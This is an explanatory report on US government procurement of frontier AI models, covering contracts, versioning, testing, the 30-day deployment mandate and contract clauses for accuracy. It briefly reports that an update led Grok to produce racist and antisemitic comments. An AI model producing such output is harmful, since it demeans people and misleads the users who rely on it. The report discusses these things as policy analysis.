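# How governments can buy frontier AI systems: requirements, testing, revision and rollback

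## What a government buys when it buys a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Few companies can build one, so most governments that want one buy access. Defence ministries use frontier models to draft documents, write code and sort intelligence, and the US military has also used them to speed up targeting. Existing procurement systems are poorly suited to buying these models. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes military buying systems that suit complex hardware, which can take decades to arrive. A supplier may change a frontier model every few weeks.

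The intelligence staff at a hypothetical military headquarters receives about 300 reports overnight and buys a model to condense them into 40 short summaries before the morning briefing. Each summary has to keep the original rating of how reliable the source is, point out where reports contradict each other, and add no new information. The commander who reads a summary will usually not read the reports behind it, so if the model drops the words "unconfirmed, single source", nobody is likely to put them back later.

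### The American purchases so far

In July 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) of the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend under each agreement, so the companies may have received less than the $800 million total.

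*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The AI companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting to logistics and intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

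Most military users met frontier models through GenAI.mil, the Department of War's web portal for AI tools on unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model and passed one million users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026. That is quick uptake for a department with about three million personnel, but the figures count people who have tried the portal and don't measure how often they came back or whether the answers were good. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026.

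On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, which is why some early reports count seven. Anthropic was not among them, after its break with the department earlier in the year.

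The eight companies do not all sell the same thing. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the cloud computing that models run on, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia offers open models, whose internals a buyer can inspect and modify. Reflection, a startup, had not yet announced a commercial product when it signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The official release gives no prices and names no models.

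The list of eight appears to have stood since then. On 27 October the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced a wider agreement with Anthropic, so civilian agencies were getting cheaper access to Claude while the Pentagon still avoided it. On 13 November, according to the date in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the Defense Department renamed its AI office, following a presidential order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office's programs and agreements continued unchanged.

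### A version, and why it is unlike ordinary software

A buyer needs to know the model version, because a brand name such as "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" does not identify what is running. A version is a fixed combination of weights, system prompt, filters and settings. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions placed before every request. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. The settings control things such as how random the output is and how long it can be. Changing any of the four creates a new version.

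This matters in practice for the intelligence staff. If the supplier tightened a filter on chemical weapons without changing the weights, the system could start returning empty summaries of reports about nerve-agent precursors. The product would have the same name and weights but would no longer do part of its job. Yet the Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil, the military edition of ChatGPT, lists features and a security accreditation and contains a promise of more features over time, but does not identify the underlying model.

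Unlike a payroll program, which computes the same salary from the same data every time, a language model can give different answers to the same request. It produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next fragment (a token), picking one, and repeating. If it summarizes the same 300 reports twice, it will probably write two different sets of summaries, and both may be fine. But a flawless demonstration is weak evidence that a model works well, because a small sample can easily miss occasional errors. Suppose one summary in a hundred, at random, omits the reliability rating. At 40 summaries a day, the staff will get a faulty one every two or three days. An evaluator who checks 20 summaries before the purchase still has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99 to the power of 20), and would have to check about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

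The buyer also cannot settle the matter by reading the code. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the line that copies the reliability rating from the report into the summary and check whether it is right. In a model, whatever makes it keep or drop the rating is spread across the weights, and researchers cannot yet read weights well enough to certify behaviour from them. Even a buyer with a full copy of the model has to learn what it does mostly by running it.

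The third difference is that the supplier keeps changing the model after the sale. Ordinary software gets updates too, but a buyer can usually predict what a patch to a payroll program will affect. Changes to a model can affect tasks that nobody meant to alter. The crudest public example comes from the month of the first awards. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that an update to Grok had led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments, in one of which it called itself "MechaHitler". This was the public chatbot, not a military edition, and the fault was obvious. It would be much harder to notice that a summariser had become slightly worse at flagging contradictions.

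### Three forms of access

The simplest arrangement is a service that the supplier hosts. The user sends text to the supplier's computers and gets an answer back, and the supplier charges by the token. GSA's October agreement with Anthropic works like this. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports a 40% discount on usage with no minimum spend, replacing an earlier offer of $1 per user. Such a service is easy to start and stop, but the supplier controls the version. Unless the contract prevents it, the supplier may withdraw a model within a month of an agency testing it.

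The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret and which the department does not allow on a commercial service. The portal's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest rating for cloud systems that handle unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a separate ChatGPT for the portal began in February 2026. In June, an OpenAI official still expected it to go live in early July, but it did not go live until the end of August. A former defence official said the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

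The second form, which the intelligence staff would need, is a copy on a classified network. The May 2026 agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 6 as covering information up to secret and Level 7 as covering highly restricted data. Such networks are separate from the public internet, so someone has to transfer and approve each new version. This gives the staff a stability that users of a hosted service lack, but their copy may lag well behind the commercial one, and the supplier will probably see less of how the model behaves in use.

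In the third form, the government buys the model as part of another company's product. The main example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. Maven dates from 2017 and for most of its history relied on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that picks out objects in images. Palantir later built Claude into it, and this was the main way Claude reached classified users.

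In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports an official's estimate that computer vision raised targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. If that is roughly right, swapping one component increased the system's output fivefold. But this is one official's estimate of speed, and it doesn't show how many of the 5,000 targets were correct. Steckler also doubts that faster processing amounts to a transformation.

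With a product like Maven, the government contracts with a company between it and the model developer, and that company writes the prompts and decides what data the model sees. An intelligence staff might get its summariser as a new button in software it already owns. Goussac and Boulanin similarly observe that military AI in general can come as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that serves several systems at once. A ministry can therefore come to depend on a frontier model without holding a competition for one.

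### The contracts, and a procedure for software

An ordinary US government contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook whose standard clauses on inspection, changes and termination give the buyer much of its protection. The company has to accept a lot of paperwork, which newcomers to government work often want to avoid.

An other transaction agreement is not covered by that rulebook, and the two sides can negotiate most of its terms. The 2025 awards were agreements of this kind, each with a two-year window, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. The department uses such agreements mainly for prototypes. If a prototype succeeds, and the original award was competitive, US law lets the department move to production with the same company without a second competition. How the agreement defines success therefore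 affects whether the department can skip that competition.

A dispute over one clause shows how far the terms are open to negotiation. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated agreement, among papers released to The Intercept, that sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both said this was a draft, and OpenAI said it had rejected the wording. However, The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. The final wording is therefore unclear, but nobody seems to dispute that the Pentagon tried to negotiate how often a model may refuse requests.

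A governmentwide schedule is closer to a catalogue. GSA negotiates prices and terms once, and agencies then place orders against them. Its OneGov initiative, described in MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform*, extends this approach to large technology suppliers and tries to standardise the terms. Ordering is quick, but terms written for every agency will not cover special needs such as reliability ratings in intelligence summaries, so a buyer with such a need has to add its own terms.

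The Software Acquisition Pathway, which often appears alongside these instruments, is the Defense Department's procedure for running a software program in short, repeated releases. It doesn't bind suppliers, so a program that follows it still needs a contract. The program office describes users' needs in fairly broad terms and agrees with users on how much time they will spend trying out the software. It aims to field usable software within about a year of starting to spend on development, then delivers improvements at least annually. Users periodically judge whether the releases have been worth the money.

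The pathway suits AI better than a single sequence from specification to delivery. Goussac and Boulanin count six phases in a typical procurement, from assessing the need to the final review, and note that with AI the phases often overlap and repeat. But the pathway is based on the assumption that the program office decides when a release happens. When a government buys a model, the supplier also releases updates on its own schedule.

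### Who buys, who tests and who authorizes

The Chief Digital and AI Office made the 2025 awards and houses the Maven program. Responsibility for testing is spread across more offices. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge, independently of the armed services, whether new equipment works with real users under realistic conditions. The office mostly approves test plans and reports on results, while the services' own test agencies run the trials. It concentrates on larger programs, so a summariser that began as a prototype might never come to its attention.

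Authorization to operate is a separate decision, in which a designated official accepts the security risk of running a system on a government network. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that the Army's software evaluations took six to eight months or longer for some vendors. Project Gatekeeper, which opened on 23 October 2026, scans submitted code automatically, and the Army says it can cut those months to minutes. That should help with the software wrapped around a model. It will not help much with the model itself, because the scan looks for vulnerabilities in code and the summariser's worst faults are not in the code. A system that an official has authorized as secure enough may therefore still write bad summaries.

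On the civilian side, GSA negotiates prices and, since August 2025, has run USAi, a shared service where agencies can try models from several suppliers before committing to one. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the rules that civilian agencies follow when they buy and use AI. Its 2025 memoranda exempt national security systems, so they would cover a summariser at a health agency but not the one at the military headquarters.

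The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models, which it has accessed largely through voluntary agreements with the developers. A buyer can learn about a model's general weaknesses from the center's findings, but by default the buyer still has to check whether the model keeps the reliability ratings on this headquarters' own reports.

The responsible person can be hard to identify. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in late November that the renamed AI office's website lists only its head and his deputy, though it used to name other officials too. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven program, even as the department was making it a program of record, with a settled place in its long-term budget.

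## Acquisition reform and the argument over speed

In a memo issued on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can go into use within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

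The office must make it possible to deploy a new model within 30 days, but Hegseth did not quite order every unit to change models every month. He made speed a primary criterion and gave the same rank to benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. But he set no minimum test that a new model must pass within the 30 days, and no period for which the old version must stay available.

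A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the department's own rules but not acts of Congress. This is a lot of power, because much of the detail on how to test and authorize software is in the department's instructions and manuals. The areas where Hegseth wants "blockers" removed include testing, certification, authorizations to operate, contracting, hiring and data sharing.

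He also ordered program managers who buy AI to insist on modular architectures. In a modular system, the parts connect through documented interfaces, so another company can replace one part without the main contractor's help. Seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, had to give a first demonstration within six months and report monthly on how fast they were deploying. A further order, to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, led to a separate dispute with suppliers.

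President Trump has also backed the 30-day target. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed on 5 June 2026, calls for deployment of new models within a month, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Kane is a former adviser to Congress and the Defense Department, and Chaudhry works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. Their criticism of the memo is more useful than most because they accept much of the case for speed.

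### The reforms of 2025

The memo followed a year of changes to the department's purchasing. Kane and Chaudhry trace it to an executive order of April 2025 on streamlining acquisition and to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Congress was pursuing similar changes. In July the armed services committees of both chambers approved drafts of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets the department's policies and spending limits. *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms* (Shane, 2025) covers the House committee's version.

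Supporters of these bills wanted to cut paperwork that keeps new companies out of defence work. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, thought Congress was cutting the wrong things. Companies had to certify their cost data on contracts above $2 million, and the bills would have raised that threshold to $10 million. The Senate version would also have let the department move some technologies straight to large-scale production without a prototype. It would have created an alternative testing pathway that relied heavily on companies to test their own products and blurred the line between developmental testing, which looks for faults under controlled conditions, and operational testing with real users. Toh and Gledhill were writing in October 2025, two months before the act became law, so their criticisms may not apply to the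 final text.

Their best example is the augmented-reality goggles that Microsoft agreed to develop for the Army in 2018, under an agreement worth up to $22 billion. Four years later, auditors found that program officials had still not defined the minimum level of user acceptance that the goggles had to reach. A member of Congress said that most soldiers who tried them had reported at least one physical impairment. After seven years and $1.5 billion, the Army had no effective prototype. The agreement was the flexible kind that reformers favour, but it lacked an acceptance threshold, a result fixed before testing that the product must reach. Neither flexibility nor excessive testing caused the failure by itself.

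Hegseth made the most direct change to testing in May 2025, when he cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by roughly half and gave the office seven days to do it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The armed services' own agencies run most of the trials, which is a point in the cut's defense, but unlike the office, those agencies work for the services that want the equipment.

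### The case for speed

Hegseth's memo mixes orders with reasons. Taken apart, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Military AI is a race, and the faster side wins.
2. Frontier models improve so quickly that a model several months old is a handicap.
3. The department's own rules are a large part of what keeps new models from their users.
4. With modular systems, a program can put in a new model quickly.
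5. A late model does more harm than an imperfect one.

If all five hold, it makes sense to demand new models within 30 days and to waive the rules that get in the way.

The best support for treating AI as a race comes from the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, inside the Maven system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Concern about slowness extends beyond Hegseth's office. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" among the weaknesses that operations in 2026 exposed.

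Kane and Chaudhry agree that there is a competition but think the 30-day rule measures the wrong thing. In their view, the military that spreads a capability most widely will win, not the one that fields the newest system first. A model that reaches a few enthusiastic offices on day 30 might be worth less than last spring's model in every headquarters. Hegseth also wants AI at every level of the force and ordered measurements of how much people use it, but he made the number of days since release, not usage, a procurement criterion.

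The claim about old models is harder to judge. One official estimated that Maven went from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it had Claude, which suggests that frontier models can make a very large difference. But that estimate compares having a frontier model with not having one. The 30-day rule is about the gap between this month's version and one from a few months ago, which is usually much smaller. The new version may also be worse at the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up, on which frontier models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. With rates that high and that far apart, the intelligence staff can infer very little from the word "latest" about whether a model will keep its reliability ratings.

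### Rules or capacity

Hegseth's complaint about the rules is better supported. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, estimates that getting an authorization to operate takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. An Army system authorized for the office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. If the Air Force certifies a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to read the Air Force's evidence before starting its own evaluation for ship turbines.

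Kane and Chaudhry give a higher figure, twelve to eighteen months for a single authorization, and mention a mid-2026 survey in which no department decision-maker reported less than six months. The estimates probably differ because they cover different systems, but even the lowest is three times the memo's limit. Even ChatGPT, one of the department's favoured projects, took about six months to reach GenAI.mil.

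The rules do slow acquisition, and even Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of some of them long overdue. But they object that waiving rules does not supply the people, facilities and data the Pentagon needs. A new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance. Pentagon-owned computing facilities take six to eighteen months to accredit, or more than two years if they are classified or complex. The department has too few people who can write usage-based contracts or recognize when a model's fluent output is made up. It often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts did not secure the rights. Courtney similarly complains that the Barrier Removal Board deals with each obstacle after someone has run into it, and does not create a standing process for one service to accept another's model.

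The administration has requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It put the request into a budget reconciliation package, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. But in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight judged in November that a reconciliation bill was becoming less likely before the new Congress arrives in January.

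If the rules were the main obstacle, the pace-setting projects should have moved quickly, since they had direct access to a board that waives rules. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the board may have waived too little or six months may have been too short.

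Toh and Gledhill go further and doubt that testing or pricing rules cause the delays. They report that former acquisition leaders trace late deliveries and weak competition to a lack of testing and price controls over a program's life. That is easy to believe for a fighter aircraft, because a fault found late can be very expensive to fix, but it is less obviously true for a hosted model that the buyer can switch off within hours.

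Hegseth's 30-day deadline is long enough for some tests. The intelligence staff needs to check about 300 summaries to have a good chance of catching a fault that appears in one out of a hundred. At 20 minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, or a bit less than a week for three analysts. They could finish with three weeks to spare if the test reports, the analysts and a classified computer are ready on the day the model comes out. If the staff first has to find analysts and get them cleared, the work will take more than a month, even with a waiver.

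Modular architecture is the least controversial part of the memo, and there are good reasons for it. A buyer who can replace one component without the main contractor's help is less dependent on any supplier, and can return to the old model more easily if a new one disappoints. But an interface only guarantees that the new model will run, not that the prompts that made the old model flag contradictions will work on it. Modularity therefore makes each new model faster to install but no faster to test. It may even increase the total amount of testing, because staff will change models more often.

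### What Congress required

The fiscal 2026 authorization act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, is partly at odds with the memo that followed three weeks later. Among the main AI provisions Courtney describes, section 1512 gave the department 180 days to write a policy on AI security and governance, covering threats such as model tampering and prompt injection (hidden text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions). Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI technologies that extends the department's existing cybersecurity rules.

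Section 1533 matters most for testing. It gave the department until June 2026 to set up a cross-functional team, which must then develop a single department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. Section 1534 adds "sandbox" environments, where people can try out AI in isolation, and Section 1535 adds a steering committee on the future of AI. The act also orders a defence AI institute at a university, though Kane and Chaudhry note that its mandate is research and training, not the regular evaluation of models.

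These requirements are statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them, but so far that has made little difference. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the department had not set up the sandbox, the evaluation team or a governance subcommittee meant to decide who is accountable for AI oversight, although all three deadlines had passed. The June presidential memorandum made assurance, meaning evidence that a model is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. In practice the job has fallen to the Responsible AI Office within the Chief Digital and AI Office, which began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order.

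The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee's version never got a floor vote, because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the war with Iran. Staff from the two chambers began to merge the bills in September. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a combined package that might include the act (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Negotiators were still working on the act, so any provisions on AI or testing in either version could still change.

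*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate bills in July and found their acquisition reforms more modest than the previous year's. The House bill aims to speed up the commercial buying reforms that Congress has already passed. The Senate bill includes many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, because senators think the department has not used the flexibility it already has. Both bills would give the government broader default rights in the intellectual property it pays for. If that provision becomes law, it could help a buyer who wants to replace a component, though it is unclear how much a company would concede over a commercial model's weights.

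### How much the existing guidance covers

A program office with the staff and the desire to test properly would still need to know what the rules require. In June 2026, Lugo and Davis of Purdue University examined this in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, which covers the Software Acquisition Pathway and its surrounding instructions and guidance.

The study used two hypothetical programs. The first, a "Targeting AI", combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and has to run near the front with a poor network connection. The second, included for comparison, is a conventional flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes from fixed rules and official data. The study took both through the pathway's planning phase and assessed whether the guidance specified what the program office should do about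 each of five concerns. A rating of "explicit" meant the guidance contained a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement. "Partial" meant the guidance was relevant but too vague to follow in a repeatable way, and "absent" meant there was no useful guidance.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | What the guidance lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific content is in supplementary documents |
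| Data governance and rights | Partial | Standards for where training data comes from and how well people labelled it |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights, software and settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Triggers for retraining or a new authorization when performance drifts |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review gate |

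Lugo and Davis judged the same core guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner on all five. This comparison is the best feature of the design, because if the guidance had also been too vague for the flight planner, the problem would have been the pathway's general looseness and would have had little to do with AI.

The reassuring result for testing depends on counting guidance from outside the pathway's core documents. The core documents say little about how to set an acceptance threshold for a system whose answers vary. Separate guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office covers this, but Lugo and Davis warn that an office that doesn't find it may fall back on tests designed for ordinary software. Their collection of documents dates from November 2025. Two months later, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all its existing AI guidance into line with his memo,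 and gave a board the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. Testing, the one concern with an explicit rating, therefore depends on documents that the department can easily change or ignore.

The rating for lifecycle management may be too generous. Lugo and Davis give considerable credit to a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which covers monitoring, rollback and performance standards for new versions. But it exempts national security systems, and a targeting program is almost certainly one.

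The study has other limitations. One person, the co-author with experience of defence acquisition, did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed. The study covers only planning, and the authors say that its findings may apply less to simpler products such as GenAI.mil. A staff that buys access to a finished model has no training data to label. The gap in traceability still applies, because an intelligence staff without a record of which version was running on a given day can't work out why the summaries changed and won't know which version to go back to.

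### Imperfect alignment and the cost of delay

The most quoted line in the memo is Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research, it means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, but the line appears in a paragraph about learning speed and cycle times, so he may have meant agreement among offices. On either reading, he wants the department to deploy without waiting for perfect alignment.

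His best argument for this is that using a system reveals its faults. He wants operators to have AI early, to report problems "within days not years", and to get fixes quickly. A unit that waits for a perfect model has nothing to use in the meantime, and in a war that delay may also kill people. But some mistakes do serious harm before an update can fix them. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 Patriot air defence batteries, running in a largely automatic mode, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three aircrew. The Patriot had decades of testing behind it and did only one job. They add that operators stop using systems they don't trust, so a rushed model could slow adoption.

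Hegseth's claim compares two quantities, and a toy model helps show what the comparison depends on. Suppose the staff can deploy a new version today or test it first. Let *q* be the chance it has a serious fault, *c* the share of such faults the test would catch, and *L* the harm if a fault reaches users. Let *b* be the benefit of having the new version for a day, and *T* the number of days testing takes.

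If the staff deploys at once, the expected harm is *q* × *L*. If it tests first, only the faults that the test misses get through, so the expected harm falls to *q* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Testing therefore saves *q* × *c* × *L* and costs *b* × *T* in lost benefit. It pays when

*q* × *c* × *L* > *b* × *T*.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and a test that catches 60% of such faults delays deployment by 30 days. With *b* set to 1, harm is measured in days of the new model's benefits, and 0.1 × 0.6 × *L* must exceed 30, so *L* must exceed 500. Testing is therefore worth the delay if a serious fault would cancel out more than about 16 months of benefits.

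Now suppose that the staff can return to the old version quickly, and that doing so removes 80% of the harm. Only a fifth of *L* remains for testing to prevent, and the threshold rises to 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. A good rollback is thus an argument for moving faster. The length of the test matters just as much:

| Days of delay | Harm above which testing pays, no rollback | The same, if rollback removes 80% of the harm |
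| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83 | 417 |
| 30 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 180 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

All of these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The value of *b* is the easiest to get wrong. A staff that already has a working model loses only the improvement while it tests a new one, because the old version keeps running. If the improvement is worth a tenth of what the whole model provides, *b* is 0.1, and the 30-day thresholds fall to 50 and 250. For a wartime headquarters that has no model and more reports than it can handle, *b* might be 10 and the thresholds 5,000 and 25,000.

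The 80% figure also assumes that somebody notices the fault and that the harm is reversible. Both assumptions are reasonable for a tool that drafts letters. But if a summary omits the words "unconfirmed, single source" and a commander orders a strike as a result, restoring last month's version cannot undo the harm. For that use, the staff should use the thresholds that assume no rollback, and the harm is likely to be far above them.

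Hegseth's sentence is probably right about a lot of office work and wrong about targeting, but his memo applies one deadline to both. The model also partly supports his impatience with authorizations. A six-month security review catches hardly any of the faults that make a summary misleading. If it caught 5% of them, the harm from those faults would have to exceed 36,000 days of benefit, almost a century, to justify the wait. Kane and Chaudhry reach a similar position without this calculation. They would make provisional security accreditation the default for models that change often, and keep a separate test that nobody could waive, to check whether the model does its job.

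## Writing requirements, inspection rights and remedies into the contract

Even a test that nobody can waive needs a written standard. When a government buys access to a supplier's model, that standard has to be in the contract. Otherwise the supplier can answer a complaint about bad summaries by saying it never agreed to a quality standard.

Officials who run Maven told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that the Defense Department first funded the program without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the officials then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

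A contract for a model needs four kinds of clause. A performance clause sets what the model must achieve, such as the share of summaries that must keep the reliability rating. A behaviour clause sets how the model must act on every task, for instance that it must acknowledge uncertainty. An access clause lists what the buyer may inspect and keep, and a remedy clause sets out what follows a breach. Staff need logs to check whether the model meets a threshold, and the supplier has little reason to worry about missing one unless the contract provides a remedy. Since December 2025, American policy has mostly dealt with behaviour and disclosure, leaving individual buyers to set performance thresholds.

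### What "accurate" has to mean

"Accurate summaries" is too vague a requirement, because two honest people could measure accuracy and get very different answers. Suppose each of the 40 summaries contains ten factual statements, and the model gets 99% of statements right. The supplier can advertise 99% accuracy, even though the commander gets about four wrong statements every morning. If the errors fall at random, roughly one summary in ten contains at least one error (1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%), so the same model is about 90% accurate if the staff counts faultless summaries instead.

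Counting alone also treats a misspelt village name as equal to a missing "unconfirmed, single source". A usable requirement for the intelligence staff might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. **Task set.** The staff tests the model on 1,000 summaries, made from 25 past nights of reports. At least five of those nights come from a crisis. Two analysts have marked every reliability rating and every contradiction in advance, and the supplier has seen none of the reports.
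2. **Error types.** A critical error is a missing or altered reliability rating, a statement that no report supports, or an empty summary. A serious error is a contradiction that the summary fails to mention. Style does not count.
3. **Threshold.** Critical errors occur in no more than one summary in 200. The model flags at least 95% of contradictions, and gives a false warning in no more than one summary in 20.
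4. **Conditions of use.** The model handles up to 600 reports a night, in English, on the secret network, and finishes by 05:30. The contract names the model version, and every summary links to the reports behind it.

Most of the details close a loophole. If empty summaries did not count as errors, a model could meet the threshold by returning nothing whenever the reports were difficult. If the contract did not limit false warnings, a model could catch every contradiction by attaching "reports conflict" to everything. The limit of 600 reports is twice the usual number because staff will need the summaries most on a busy night, which a promise to handle 300 would not cover.

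The supplier should not see the task set, because it could tune the model to those reports. OMB gives similar advice in M-25-22, its April 2025 memo on buying AI. According to GAO's summary, agencies should test with data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles the data they will use in practice as closely as possible. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet, so the staff will have to make their own.

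The threshold is the hardest part to choose. One critical error in 200 summaries means one every five days, which may be too many. A sensible way to start is to measure the analysts who write the summaries now. If they drop a rating once in 100 summaries, the clause demands an improvement, and if they do so once in 1,000, it accepts a much worse service in exchange for speed. (How many test summaries it takes to prove such a rate is a statistical question for the testing stage.)

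A frontier AI company will probably not guarantee any of this, because it sells the same model to many customers and does not control the prompts they write. An integrator such as Palantir does write the prompts, so it can more easily promise a result. If nobody will promise one, the staff can still use the same text as an acceptance threshold, and decline to accept or pay for a version that does not meet it.

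### Truthfulness, neutrality and lawful use

The main American rules on model behaviour come from OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually known as M-26-04. It carries out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and requires agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers to favour a dogma.

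Truth-seeking is fairly close to what the intelligence staff wants, and OMB says it will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. But the principle doesn't specify test tasks, types of error or an acceptable error rate. If the model omits the reliability rating from one summary in 200, the staff and the supplier could argue indefinitely about whether it is truthful.

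M-26-04 does not bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Defense Department issued its own version on 20 October 2026, in a memo by John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memo's three attachments: a form on which the office that needs the model selects the disclosures it wants, standard wording for the solicitation, and standard wording for the contract. Components may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. OMB had told agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March, and the Department of Energy (2026) had sent its contracting staff a letter on the principles in May.

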